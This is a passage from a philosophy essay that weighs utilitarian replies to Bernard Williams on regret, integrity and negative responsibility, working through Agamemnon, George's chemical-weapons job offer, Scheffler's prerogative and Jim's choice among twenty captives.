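Hurka's argument is less convincing when the lost good would have gone to the same person. McIntyre (1996) imagines a reader who chooses an Edith Wharton novel over a collection of Wharton's short stories because she correctly expects to enjoy the novel more. She may still miss the pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. But if pleasure is all that matters, it is unclear what was better about the stories. Hurka answers that she can wish for a lesser good simply because it was good, without thinking it was better in any way. But McIntyre's reader seems to miss something specific to short stories, and a theory based only on amounts of pleasure cannot explain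 why it is worth missing.

Hurka also thinks we should divide our feelings in proportion to the goods at stake, so that a person who made the better choice feels more pleasure at what she gained than regret at what she lost. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a holiday, but it would have Agamemnon feel more satisfaction than regret, which most people would find rather chilling in a father. Hurka could add that Agamemnon brought about an evil instead of merely forgoing a good. But as long as the gain is larger, proportion still seems to require that he be pleased on balance.

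### Separate people as separate ends

The most developed utilitarian reply comes from Richard Yetter Chappell, who starts with a version of the charge that concerns people. Peter Singer described one form of utilitarianism as treating sentient beings like receptacles, so that it does not matter if one breaks, provided we can pour its contents into another without spilling any.

Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, imagines Connie, a consequentialist who has two poison victims to treat and enough antidote for one. Because she calculates that the total will be the same whichever she saves, she feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that something is badly wrong with her. She should be torn, because each victim gives her a separate reason, and the two reasons are equally strong.

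He blames Connie's attitude on one version of the theory. Token-monistic utilitarians think that only total welfare is good in itself, and their single basic desire is that it should be as large as possible. Token-pluralistic utilitarians think that each person's welfare is good in itself, Ann's and Bill's alike, so they have a separate desire for each person's welfare and give these desires equal weight. When the desires conflict, they choose the larger total. Both kinds of utilitarian therefore perform the same acts, but they differ in what they care about and in what they have reason to regret.

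Chappell says there is nothing to regret about investing $5 to earn $10, since you only wanted to be richer. But if you impose a small harm on one person to bring a large benefit to another, the harm remains regrettable for the first person's sake, even though the benefit outweighs it. On this view, Agamemnon could consistently believe that sailing was right and grieve for Iphigenia, because nothing the army gained was good for her.

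Seth Lazar objected that the view Chappell condemns is a straw man. He argued that total well-being consists of individual people's well-being, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must also value its parts for their own sake. Chappell (2018) quotes this objection in *Constitutive Instrumentality* in order to answer it, and an example in his earlier paper suggests how. He is indifferent between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right. Each pleasure would be part of what he wants, but he wants neither in particular. Connie regards people in much the same way, though it is possible to regard them otherwise.

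Chappell's reply largely defeats the claim that anyone who adds up welfare must treat people as interchangeable. His *Separate people have independent value*, a later companion piece to *Value Receptacles*, argues that only theories that add up welfare fully respect the separateness of persons. On this view, five people tortured to death are five separate tragedies, and someone who does not think this five times as bad as one such death has failed to count some of them.

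The reply raises a few problems. A utilitarian cannot have a separate desire for the welfare of someone he has never heard of. Chappell suggests that a general concern for strangers can take the place of the desires he would have if he knew them. The reply also does not by itself explain why it would be wrong to kill a woman in her prime and replace her with someone slightly happier. Chappell proposes that death is also bad because it thwarts a person's plans. This explains why the exchange is wrong when the substitute is only slightly happier, but a direct utilitarian would still have to accept it if the substitute were sufficiently happier.

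Chappell's reply also works much better for people than for the other things they care about. It answers Williams about Iphigenia but not about the landowner's lime trees, because Chappell leaves open whether the goods within one person's life are interchangeable, and on his view we have reason to regret losing the trees only for the sake of those who are worse off without them.

### Regret as a useful habit

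A utilitarian might instead defend regret by its effects. Suppose one commander sleeps soundly after every battle, and another goes over each death and asks whether he could have avoided it. The second will probably look harder for alternatives next time. An indirect utilitarian can therefore recommend a disposition to feel regret, just as he recommends a disposition to keep promises, and accept that it will sometimes cause pain that does no good.

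This explains why we should teach children to feel bad about breaking their word, and why a person can feel too much regret, which the appeal to separate values does not. In 1973 Williams described a utilitarian argument that bad feelings about a justified act are irrational because they achieve nothing. This account also answers that argument, because such feelings often do achieve something.

But an attitude can be useful without being appropriate. Suppose that Nell is dying when she reports Tom, and will never have to choose between friends again. Her regret can no longer improve her conduct. A utilitarian can explain why she feels it, since habits persist after they stop being useful, but he has not shown that she has anything to regret. And if Nell believed that the only point of regret was to improve her conduct, she would find it hard to keep regretting that she reported Tom, because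 she is thinking about him when she regrets it. Williams made a similar point about self-blame, that it is hard to see how a man can blame himself while thinking of the blame as a way to produce good effects.

Utilitarians do best to combine the two accounts. Iphigenia's loss makes Agamemnon's grief appropriate, and the effects of grief determine how far he should encourage it. Hurka's use of "rational" allows for this, because he calls regret rational when it is fitting in itself, whether or not it does any good.

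### What Iphigenia could complain of

Even the combined account leaves out the fact that Agamemnon killed Iphigenia himself. A sailor who heard about her death could regret it for her sake, and on Chappell's view he would have the same reason to do so as Agamemnon, a reason that would be unchanged if lightning had killed her. But Agamemnon may think that her mother has a complaint against him that she does not have against the sailor. McIntyre holds that, strictly speaking, we can regret only what is connected with our own choices, and that we merely deplore other misfortunes. Williams later used the term "agent-regret" for what a person can feel only about his own actions.

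The gap is clearest when nobody loses any welfare. Suppose Nell promised her dying uncle never to sell his violin, and years later sells it to pay for a neighbour's operation. Unless we count the wishes of the dead, nobody is worse off. Hurka explains regret by a lost instance of pleasure and Chappell explains it by a loss to a separate person, but Nell's choice involves neither. She may still reasonably feel that she has let her uncle down.

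A utilitarian can answer that people who act for the best do not wrong anyone. For example, a doctor with only one dose of medicine gives it to the patient who will benefit more. She may be very sorry for the other patient, but she has not wronged him, and an apology would be out of place. Perhaps Nell and Agamemnon feel as they do because killing and promise-breaking are usually wrong, and the feeling carries over to the rare cases where they are not.

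This reply is serious because Williams never gave a general account of which overridden claims leave a remainder. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, argues that he needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Many defeated reasons leave no remainder, such as a reason to take the scenic route when one is late. A defender of Williams could say that a remainder arises when the person who loses out had a claim on the agent in particular. Iphigenia had such a claim on her father and the uncle had one on Nell, whereas the doctor's two patients had the same claim to a single dose.

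Other moral theorists also have trouble with such claims. Queloz (2024), in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics*, describes Williams' later criticism of a much wider outlook, which Williams called the morality system and which includes Kant's ethics. On that outlook, if an act was morally justified, nobody can have a justified moral complaint about it. People may lose a great deal when someone does the right thing, but none of it counts as a moral loss.

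A consequentialist could try to account for the wrong by counting broken promises as bad in themselves. But then, other things being equal, he would have to tell Nell to break her promise if doing so would prevent two strangers from breaking similar ones. He would also have to regard her broken promise as no more her concern than either of theirs.

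## George, the weapons laboratory and the integrity objection

The integrity objection, Williams' best-known argument against utilitarianism, extends the complaint about Nell's broken promise to whatever a person has built his life around. Williams introduced it in his half of Smart and Williams, partly through the story of a chemist called George.

George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His poor health rules out many jobs. His wife works to support the family, which puts them all under strain because they have small children and struggle to look after them. The children are suffering for it. An older chemist who knows all this offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he is not too keen on them himself, but that the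 laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a man of about his age who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist admits in confidence that he is making the offer partly because this man's zeal alarms him. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Suppose that if George accepted the job, his wife and children would gain 30 units of well-being, and people who would suffer less if the research went more slowly would gain 70. George would lose 20, because he would hate the work more than he would enjoy the salary. Total well-being would rise by 80, so a utilitarian would tell him to take the job. Williams thought that a utilitarian would also find this answer obvious.

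A utilitarian might look for more remote effects that change the result, such as other chemists following George's example. Williams doubted that they would, since George is not a public figure and other people have probably already made up their minds about such work. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, a doctoral thesis that defends utilitarianism, makes the better suggestion that George's opposition to these weapons will for decades affect how he votes, which marches he joins and what he says to his friends. If he takes the job, he will hear more arguments for the weapons and have a personal interest in believing them. If his opposition would have done 3 units of good a year for 30 years, giving it up would lose 90 units, more than the 80 gained.

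A utilitarian could therefore advise George to refuse the job in more versions of the story than one might expect. But Williams could always rewrite the story to make the rival candidate more dangerous, and he cared less about the verdict than about how a utilitarian reaches it.

### From the general happiness to George's convictions

Williams' argument depends on the idea of a project, which he never defined. His examples include getting food for one's family, following an intellectual interest and supporting a political cause. Venkatesh suggests that a project is something a person approves of and consciously uses to guide their actions, so mere habits and addictions do not count.

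A commitment is a project with which someone is deeply identified. Williams said people can be committed to a person, a cause, an institution, a career, their own genius or the pursuit of danger. A strong desire is not enough to make something a commitment. A starving man may want food more than he has ever wanted anything, but eating is not what his life is about. Venkatesh contrasts someone who enjoys a tune from an opera with an opera-lover, who studies the form, keeps up with new productions and defends its value in arguments. If the opera-lover stopped caring about opera, she would be a rather different person.

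The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A utilitarian has the general project of bringing about as much satisfaction as possible.
2. This project needs other projects to work on. If people wanted nothing except that everyone should get what they want, there would be nothing to give them.
3. These other projects cannot all be selfish. A theory that ignored every desire concerning other people would recognise only egoism and universal benevolence, and miss most of what people care about.
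4. Some of them are commitments. People with commitments are often happier than people without them, but they get this happiness by pursuing something else for its own sake. George wants to see the weapons abolished, not to enjoy having opposed them.
5. A utilitarian should therefore be glad that people have commitments, at least when these do no harm.
6. But when a utilitarian decides what to do, he has to treat his own commitment as one source of satisfaction among all those he can affect, and act against it whenever that would produce a higher total.
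7. The total depends heavily on other people's projects. If George's rival were less zealous, the case for taking the job would be much weaker.
8. So a utilitarian George would not act on his own convictions. He would be "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available outcome.
9. This cuts him off from the convictions that his actions ought to flow from, and Williams called it an attack on his integrity "in the most literal sense".

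The early steps of Williams' argument show less than they may seem to. Venkatesh borrows an example from Parfit, who imagined people with nothing in their lives but muzak and potatoes. They prefer muzak to silence and potatoes to gruel but are not deeply attached to either. A utilitarian would know exactly what to do for them, so the general project requires only that people have preferences, not that they have commitments.

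Even if commitments make people happier, it does not follow that a utilitarian should have any himself. Venkatesh makes this point with a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman. A child falls through the ice in the middle of a pond, and several adults are standing around the edge, all equally far from her. One adult could save her, but if two went out, the ice would break and endanger them all. If you know that nobody else will go, you should go, even though it would be a disaster if everyone did. Commitments might be similar. It would be terrible if everyone gave them up, but one person might do the most good by giving up his own while everyone else keeps theirs.

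Williams has therefore not shown that utilitarians contradict themselves by telling people both to have commitments and to give them up. But the rest of his argument requires only that George has a commitment and that utilitarians have no reason to think him foolish to have it.

### Why George's distress does not settle the matter

A utilitarian can reply that he has already taken George's convictions into account, because he counted the satisfaction George would get from acting on them and found it outweighed by the good that taking the job would do. Williams thought this a reasonable answer for many projects. A man who was looking forward to a film can hardly complain if he has to miss it to drive his neighbour to hospital. But Williams thought the answer inadequate for commitments.

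One might think the utilitarian's only mistake is setting George's loss too low. If opposing these weapons is central to his life, working on them might make him miserable. If we raise his loss from 20 to 120, taking the job lowers the total by 20, so the utilitarian tells him to refuse.

However, the utilitarian's reason is now that the work would upset George. Suppose a doctor could give him a pill that would let him work on nerve gas without a qualm. If the pill is safe, a utilitarian should tell him to take both the pill and the job, since everyone else would still gain 100 and George would no longer suffer. But George is distressed because he objects to the weapons. He would probably think the pill made things worse, because he would then be helping to make nerve gas and would not even mind.

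Williams said that someone in George's position regards feelings such as revulsion as indications of what he thinks is right and wrong. While George sees his revulsion this way, he cannot treat it as a discomfort to weigh against other people's. If he does see it as a discomfort, he has already adopted the utilitarian point of view, from which his feelings can count for little. They may count for nothing if the utilitarian excludes them along with the majority's prejudice.

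Accusing George of squeamishness does not show whether his objection is sound, because it directs his attention away from the weapons and toward his own unpleasant feelings. Williams did admit that the accusation can be unsettling and may rightly lead someone to ask whether he is serious about his objection.

Williams also remarked that George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity. A utilitarian can take into account how she would feel if he came home ashamed every night. But she may care whether he has betrayed his convictions, not only whether he is miserable. Williams found it unclear how a utilitarian would describe that concern.

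George believes that it is wrong to work on these weapons even when his refusal will make things worse. The utilitarian can still fairly reply that if this belief is false, George should give it up, however deeply he holds it. In discussing distress, Williams shows only that George cannot find out whether the belief is true by measuring how bad he would feel, not that it is true. Williams thought that George should begin by trying to understand his reactions, rather than discount them or simply add them to the calculation.

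### What kind of objection it is

Philosophers disagree about what Williams thought was wrong with the utilitarian approach to George's case. There are four main readings, and a reply to one may not answer another.

| Reading | Williams' complaint | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Demandingness | Utilitarians require George to give up too much | Letting him give up less |
| Undervalued integrity | Utilitarians leave something good out of the total | Including it |
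| Alienation | George cannot think as a utilitarian and stay committed | Showing that he can, or that he should not be committed |
| Agency | Utilitarians misdescribe what makes an action George's own | A better account of action |

The demandingness reading owes much to Samuel Scheffler. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) pointed out that Williams cannot merely be complaining that utilitarianism may require people to abandon their projects, because almost every moral theory requires this when things are bad enough. He suggested that the problem is one of proportion. People care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and they do so without first finding out what those projects are worth to the world. A utilitarian nevertheless tells them to give each project only as much time and energy as its impersonal value justifies. On this reading,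 it does not matter whether other people's projects are to blame. George would have the same complaint if a flood, rather than a zealous rival, made it best for him to give up his cause.

This is a good objection, but Williams probably had a different one in mind. He mentioned our "apparently boundless obligation" to improve the world and said that utilitarians need to explain how to limit it, but added that this question does not bear directly on cases like George's. He also thought that utilitarians were probably right to tell Jim, the traveller, to kill one captive to save nineteen, although that would be at least as great a sacrifice for Jim as taking the job would be for George.

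Marshall's master's thesis, *The Meaning of Integrity* (2025), adds that the requirements of an impartial theory can threaten a person's integrity even when they agree with his commitments. Suppose George's rival withdraws, and total utility is now higher if George refuses the job. He can do what he wanted all along. But if he is a consistent utilitarian, he refuses because the total has changed, and he would have accepted the day before. Nobody has asked him to give anything up, yet his convictions still have no direct influence on what he does.

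Some evidence supports the second reading, on which utilitarians undervalue integrity. Williams said that direct utilitarians make integrity as a value "more or less unintelligible". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he was not proposing integrity as another value for utilitarians to weigh. Williams also rejected the closely related suggestion that utilitarians need only count how much a person would lose by abandoning a central project.

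A utilitarian might not even be able to include the effect on George's well-being in a sum. Edward Harcourt argued in 1998 that people do not always rank their options. An honest judge does not weigh a bribe against her duty, even if she could give the money to famine relief. In the same way, George may not consider the laboratory job an option at all. If its effect on his well-being also could not be compared with other effects, a utilitarian could not add it to them. Venkatesh replies that the effect could still be comparable even if George never compares the jobs. An athlete may regard missing training as out of the question, but an outsider can still ask whether she would have a better life if she gave up sport.

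Venkatesh himself prefers the alienation reading, which he sets out in three steps:

1. Nobody can be committed to a project while regarding it impartially or as dispensable.
2. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism regards all his projects impartially and as dispensable.
3. Therefore, nobody who accepts utilitarianism can have commitments.

Someone who regards a project impartially does not value it more just because it is his own, but he regards it as dispensable only if he treats acting against it as a real option. He can imagine circumstances in which he would act against it without treating this as a real option. George would have to be a dangerous fanatic to refuse the job if Satan threatened to torture all of humanity unless he took it. But a committed person does not normally count betraying his cause among the things he might do today. Williams described someone who finds certain acts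 unthinkable, in that they never occur to him. A utilitarian cannot rule out options in this way, since any of them might produce the most well-being.

Williams' wording supports this reading. He asked how anyone could see a commitment as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one", rather than saying that no one should, and he called the utilitarian demand "absurd", not wrong.

One could resist the second step on the grounds that a utilitarian might be so sure a project would never conflict with the general good that he would never think of giving it up, as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought. Venkatesh replies that such confidence would rarely be justified. George's case supports this reply, since few causes seem less likely to conflict with human happiness than opposition to chemical weapons, yet his does.

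The first step is also open to doubt. A village doctor may be devoted to her patients and still plan to leave them for a month if an earthquake strikes the next province. It seems wrong to say that she is not really committed to them. Perhaps a utilitarian could be committed to his work in the same way, by giving it his full attention and reconsidering it only when something drastic happens. Peter Railton has developed a reply of this kind for love and friendship.

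On the agency reading, the objection is that utilitarians misunderstand action in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, agency is always some particular person's agency. The encyclopedia suggests that if everyone gave up every deep project except maximising utility, they would resemble a swarm of bees more than people cooperating. This seems exaggerated, since someone who devotes her life to reducing suffering still makes up her own mind and may be more strong-willed than most of us.

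Marshall offers a more careful version. He says people have integrity if their motives are their own and last over time, and if they decide what to do in the light of those motives. He does not regard it as a virtue that some people have more of than others. His example is a diner choosing between two pork dishes, schnitzel and spaghetti carbonara. Most people can just ask which they would enjoy more. A committed vegetarian cannot put the pig out of her mind for the evening, and if she could, she would not be committed. Marshall does not claim that commitments always prevail. A utilitarian might persuade George to take the job, but George could not find the decision obvious unless he looked at his own life as if it were somebody else's.

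Marshall therefore thinks that Williams was describing how agents are, not complaining that utilitarians are unfair to them. This fits Williams' summary that utilitarianism "cannot coherently describe the relations between a man's projects and his actions". But Marshall limits commitments to judgements about right and wrong, whereas Williams' examples included a person's own genius and the pursuit of danger. If almost everyone of sound mind has integrity, it is also hard to see how a moral theory could attack it, although a theory could fail to account for it.

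The text supports the alienation and agency readings best, and they fit together. Williams thought that a person's actions are his own partly because they come from his convictions. If he was right, someone who tried to live as a utilitarian would have to view his own convictions from outside, and would become alienated from his actions.

### Wicked and trivial commitments

Sarah Conly, an American philosopher who replied to Williams in 1983, objected that a commitment does not deserve protection merely because someone holds it deeply. George's rival may have built his life around making better nerve gas. If he gave it up for the general good, he would no longer be acting on his convictions, so his integrity would suffer as much as George's. Another man may live for his matchbox collection and refuse to miss an auction when his neighbour needs an ambulance. We do not think that either man's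 commitment should exempt him from moral demands.

This reply is very strong against anyone who thinks that integrity is valuable in itself and ought to limit what morality requires. Williams did not say that every commitment should prevail, and he expected utilitarians to discourage harmful projects. On the agency reading, he can agree that the rival would be alienated too. People are alienated when they are told to set aside what they live for, and sometimes we may want that to happen.

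Williams still needs to explain why he said it would be wrong for George to take the job but did not say this about the matchbox collector and the ambulance. The collector has integrity too, so the difference must have something to do with what George is committed to. We sympathise with George largely because we think there is something terrible about making nerve gas, and a reader who saw nothing wrong with it would probably think that he should put his children first. The integrity objection explains why George cannot treat his conviction as one more satisfaction, but we need other reasons to think that he should act on it.

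### Morality and the personal point of view

David Brink, another American defender of utilitarianism, gave a three-part reply in 1986. First, he argued that utilitarianism is a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure, so George need not go through life adding up satisfactions. Second, if a good life consists partly in pursuing worthwhile projects, and not just in pleasant feelings, a utilitarian can count George's loss as serious even if he soon gets used to the laboratory. Third, Brink thought that any remaining conflict raises a question about the authority of morality. George might agree that he morally ought to take the job and still ask whether he has good enough reason to do what morality requires.

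The second part is an improvement because it deals with the pill. A George who made nerve gas cheerfully would still have lost something that made his life worth living. But his loss would be one amount among others, so a large enough benefit to strangers would outweigh it.

The distinction between criterion and procedure helps George less than it would help most people. It explains why he need not calculate in everyday decisions. But the older chemist has now told him all the relevant facts, and George wants to know what it would be right to do. A utilitarian who answers truthfully has to tell him to take the job.

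Brink's last point seems to misidentify George's conflict. George thinks it is morally wrong to work on these weapons, so he is not weighing morality against his private concerns, and he would not see his opposition to chemical warfare as part of his personal point of view. Brink's point would apply to a man who wants to finish his novel while other people need his help, and who wonders whether morality should always come first.

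### Integrity in an unjust world

The British philosopher Elizabeth Ashford thinks the integrity objection can be turned against its supporters. In *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000), she asks what kind of integrity is worth having. A plantation owner may live in perfect harmony with his convictions as long as he never asks how his workers live. If such harmony is worth little, valuable integrity has to rest on a true view of one's obligations to other people.

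In the actual world, those obligations are extremely demanding. Venkatesh argues that any plausible moral theory will tell people to set their commitments aside to save a life in an emergency. Because extreme poverty exists alongside great wealth, and the global economy connects the two, people in rich countries face such emergencies all the time. A violinist who gives every spare hour and pound to her music could have saved lives with some of that time and money. Once she sees this, she cannot easily regard her life as an expression of what she believes in, whether or not she is a utilitarian.

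Ashford argues that even Williams' own account of our obligations leads to this result, and that no such account can easily explain how to avoid the conflict. She thinks it is a strength of utilitarianism that it makes the conflict explicit. She also thinks we could realistically bring about a world in which utilitarian obligations would not seriously interfere with people's projects. George's predicament illustrates her point fairly well. He has to choose between his family and his convictions because his society pays for weapons laboratories and offers a sick chemist with small children no other way to make a living.

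An opponent could question the comparison with emergencies. The paper *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* denies that our obligation to rescue a particular person in front of us implies, by analogy, an equally demanding obligation to humanity in general. If that is right, the violinist is not obliged to stop practising in order to help humanity in general.

Ashford's argument is persuasive against the demandingness reading. If every decent theory demands a great deal in a world like ours, it is unfair to single out utilitarians for blame. The argument is less effective against the alienation reading, as Venkatesh recognises. In Ashford's better world, a utilitarian violinist could play all day with a clear conscience. But she would still regard her music as something to give up if doing so would produce more good overall, and it would only be luck that she never had to.

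### The committed utilitarian

In the central passage of his argument, Williams contrasts a person's "own project and decision" with the decision that utilitarian calculation requires. Venkatesh points out that this contrast is false, because maximising well-being could be somebody's own project. Some people in the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, have built their lives around that project.

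Suppose the older chemist makes the same offer to Ruth, who lives simply, gives away half her income and chose chemistry because she thought it would let her do the most good. She hates chemical weapons as much as George does. She takes the job, works as slowly as she dares, and cries in the car park. She is acting from her deepest conviction, and she would betray herself if she refused. She has at least as much integrity as George, in Williams' sense.

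Williams could say that Ruth depends on other people being unlike her. Her project is to help others with their projects, so she would have little to do if everyone were like her. This is true, but doctors also depend on other people being ill, and nobody thinks that doctors lack integrity.

A more interesting difficulty is that Ruth may not count as committed to utilitarianism by Venkatesh's own standard. Suppose she learned that she would do slightly more good if she stopped being a utilitarian and became a devoted gardener. As a utilitarian, she should try to make that change. She therefore regards even her central project as dispensable, which a commitment cannot be on Venkatesh's definition. He mentions this problem in a note but leaves it aside because he thinks Williams' supporters are mostly concerned about commitments to other things. But anyone who can see that Ruth is committed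 has a reason to doubt the definition.

Ruth shows that a person can live by utilitarianism without becoming a mere channel for other people's projects, so Williams' word "absurd" was too strong. His objection is stronger in the case of George, who already has a different commitment. A utilitarian can only advise George to become more like Ruth. Venkatesh accepts roughly this conclusion, and says that utilitarians should argue that people ought not to have commitments of the kind Williams described. This position is consistent, but few people would want to give up so much, and it is very different from the usual claim that utilitarians can leave our ordinary attachments as they are.

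### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler responded to the integrity objection by changing the theory. He proposed what he called an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own projects more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. In a simple version, each person may multiply his own costs by some number M, which is greater than 1. If C is what George would lose by taking the job and G is what everyone else would lose by his refusal, he may refuse as long as

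M × C ≥ G.

In George's case, C is 20 and G is 100.

| M | George's weighted cost | Good forgone by others | May he refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarianism) | 20 | 100 | No |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | No |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | Yes, but only just |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | Yes |

Utilitarians have often allowed people to pay special attention to themselves, but for a different reason. Henry Sidgwick observed that each of us knows his own needs best and has more opportunities to meet them. People who neglect themselves may also soon become useless to everyone else. Both points suggest that we produce the highest total by looking after ourselves. They don't justify George in refusing the job once we know that the total is higher if he takes it, whereas Scheffler's prerogative would let him refuse even then.

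Scheffler called theories of this kind hybrids. Like consequentialism, they always permit people to produce the best outcome, but they do not always require it. George may therefore take the job if he wishes. Scheffler did not add a rule against doing what is best, since he found it surprisingly difficult to say what could justify one.

Shelly Kagan pointed out a problem with this in 1984. The prerogative lets people allow harm for the sake of their own projects, but it seems equally to let them cause harm. Suppose George is also a candidate for a teaching post worth 20 units to him. He could be sure of getting it by framing the other candidate for theft, which would leave her 100 units worse off. At M = 10, his gain counts for 200, so he may frame her. At M = 3, it counts for 60, so he may not, but then he may not refuse the laboratory job either. The figures are the same in both cases,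 so any value of M that permits the refusal also permits the crime.

Kagan's objection also applies to a more general strategy. *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality* describes philosophers who start from consequentialism, modify it only as far as integrity requires, and hope to arrive at ordinary morality's broad permission to do as we like provided we do no harm. Respect for people's projects might explain why we may often do as we like, but not why we must do no harm, because a person may need to harm somebody to carry out his projects.

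Scheffler revised the prerogative to avoid the objection in an essay in the 1994 edition of his book. An obvious revision would let people use the multiplier only when they allow harm, not when they cause it. George could then refuse the laboratory job but could not frame his competitor. This gives the answers most people want, but it relies on a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. A theory that multiplies the agent's losses does not explain that difference, since George's career matters just as much to him in both cases.

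Even if the repair succeeds, the prerogative probably does not answer Williams. He thought it would be wrong for George to take the job, whereas Scheffler says only that George may refuse. George also did not ask for an exemption, and if a colleague assured him that he was entitled to put his own concerns first, he might answer that he was thinking about the people the weapons would kill.

It is also unclear what the prerogative should multiply. Suppose that, despite his distress, the salary and his children's recovery would leave George 5 units better off overall. His loss is then −5, and multiplying it by 10 gives −50, so the prerogative does not help him justify refusing the job, although he opposes the weapons as much as ever. Scheffler can avoid this by weighting the damage to George's projects instead of the change in his well-being. This fits Scheffler's own description of the prerogative,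 which concerns the energy and attention that people give to their projects. But we would then need to measure how much the job damages George's opposition to chemical warfare, and he might well refuse to put a figure on that damage, as the landowner refused to price his limes.

Above all, George would still be thinking about his conviction in the way Williams objected to. If M is 10 and George would lose 20 units by accepting, he may refuse when others would lose 199 units but must accept when they would lose 201. His opposition to the weapons is still one satisfaction among others, although it now counts ten times as much. Scheffler has a good answer to people who think utilitarians ask too much of us, and many readers will find that complaint more pressing than Williams' own. But giving George's convictions more weight will not satisfy someone who objects to entering them in a calculation.

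In Scheffler's defence, Williams also needed some limit. He did not think George should refuse the job whatever the consequences, and wrote that it might be "a mark of sense" to believe that any type of act could become right if the alternative were awful enough. If the rival was about to perfect a weapon that would kill a million people, George should presumably take the job. Scheffler can at least say what the limit depends on, while Williams left George to judge when he had reached it.

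## Jim, the twenty captives and responsibility for what others do

If George refuses the job, some research goes faster, but in Williams' companion case a refusal leads to a massacre. Jim, on a botanical expedition, arrives by accident in the square of a small South American town, where twenty people are tied up against a wall with armed men in front of them. The captain explains that he picked the captives at random from the townspeople, and that a soldier called Pedro is about to shoot them all to discourage protests against the government. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he declines, Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim wonders whether he could grab a gun and hold off the soldiers, but that would clearly get him and all the captives killed. The captives and the other villagers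 understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

A utilitarian compares one death with twenty and tells Jim to shoot. Some opponents of utilitarianism try to escape this conclusion by doubting that such a captain would keep his word. Williams called that kind of argument "a cop-out" in a paper of 1976, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. If p is the chance that the captain keeps his promise, the expected number of deaths if Jim shoots is

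1 + 19 × (1 − p) = 20 − 19p,

compared with 20 if he refuses. Shooting therefore does better for any p above zero, and even at one chance in ten it saves 1.9 lives on average. Distrust of the captain would favour refusing only if he might also spare people after a refusal, and Williams ruled that out. He thought that people who expect a cruel man to be a liar as well are relying on the unity of the vices, "a psychologically unsound principle".

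### Responsibility for what one fails to prevent

Williams used the case to examine negative responsibility, the doctrine that one is as responsible for what one allows or fails to prevent as for what one does. In his half of Smart and Williams, he argued that consequentialists are committed to it, roughly as follows:

1. Only states of affairs have ultimate value.
2. What matters about an act is therefore the difference between what happens if the agent does it and what happens if he does not.
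3. That difference is the same whether or not somebody else's decision forms a link in the causal chain.
4. So if Jim is responsible for anything, he is just as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for deaths he causes.

Williams used "responsible" to mean only that, on utilitarianism, Jim must give equal weight to deaths he causes and deaths he fails to prevent, not that Jim would deserve the same blame as Pedro. If a flood would drown all twenty captives unless Jim shot one of them, a utilitarian would do the same sum as in Pedro's case, apart from any pleasure or distress Pedro felt at the killing. The fact that Pedro had decided to kill would not count in itself.

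The doctrine extends a familiar idea about impartiality. Most moral outlooks hold that a benefit does not matter more just because I receive it. Consequentialists add that a harm does not matter more just because I produce it. Williams thought this extension helps explain why consequentialism attracts high-minded people and is also part of what is wrong with it.

*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) describes how the doctrine also helps to explain why utilitarianism is so demanding. If Jim is responsible for every death he could prevent, his duties don't end when he leaves the square. Williams set that problem aside, as he did with George, because hardly anyone would think it adequate for Jim to reply that the captives were none of his business.

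### What Pedro does and what Jim makes happen

If Jim refuses, his refusal leads to Pedro's killing twenty people. Williams accepted that this is an outcome of the refusal in a weak sense, because Pedro would not have done it if Jim had accepted. But he denied that Jim would make it happen. Jim could do that only by making Pedro shoot, and declining an offer doesn't make him shoot, so the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

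Williams therefore thought it misleading to picture Jim as acting on the world through Pedro, as if Pedro were a lever. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal gives him an opportunity to carry them out. Williams thought it more revealing to consider how Pedro's projects affect Jim's decision. Pedro and the captain have arranged things so that Jim can save people only by killing, and on the utilitarian view their plans largely determine what Jim ought to do.

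Williams based this argument on the difference between a person's own projects and someone else's, rather than on the difference between acting and doing nothing. He thought that hardly any moral outlook could manage without the latter distinction, but that it is unclear and gives way in very difficult cases. His approach works well if Jim refuses, since Pedro plainly does the killing for purposes that are not Jim's, but less well if Jim accepts. Jim would then shoot a man to save nineteen, while the death served the captain's aim of frightening protesters. If projects decide whose killing it is, there seems to be a strong case that this one is the captain's too.

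*Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* reads Williams as claiming that an act can be right or wrong only if the agent could reasonably be responsible for it. The paper argues that consequentialists can adopt a robust account of responsibility and accept its surprising results, using coercion as an example. Jim is under something like coercion whichever option he takes, so we might well blame the captain for the single death as well as for the twenty. But even if the captain is to blame for everything, Jim still has to decide what to do.

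### Why the answer is not obvious

Although Williams thought the utilitarian "probably right" about Jim, he denied that the answer is obvious. The utilitarian has nothing left to ask after counting the deaths and checking for side effects, but Williams thought Jim's decision raises further questions. How far is an objection to killing people just an objection to their being killed? How much does it matter that the people at risk are standing in front of Jim, rather than living elsewhere or in the future? And why does the difference between one's own projects and other people's seem to matter less for Jim than for George?

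Marshall takes the case to show that Jim can reasonably have misgivings about shooting even if it is the best thing to do. A utilitarian can accept that Jim will have something to regret, as Agamemnon did. But Williams meant that the difficulty arises before Jim acts, while he is still working out what he should do.

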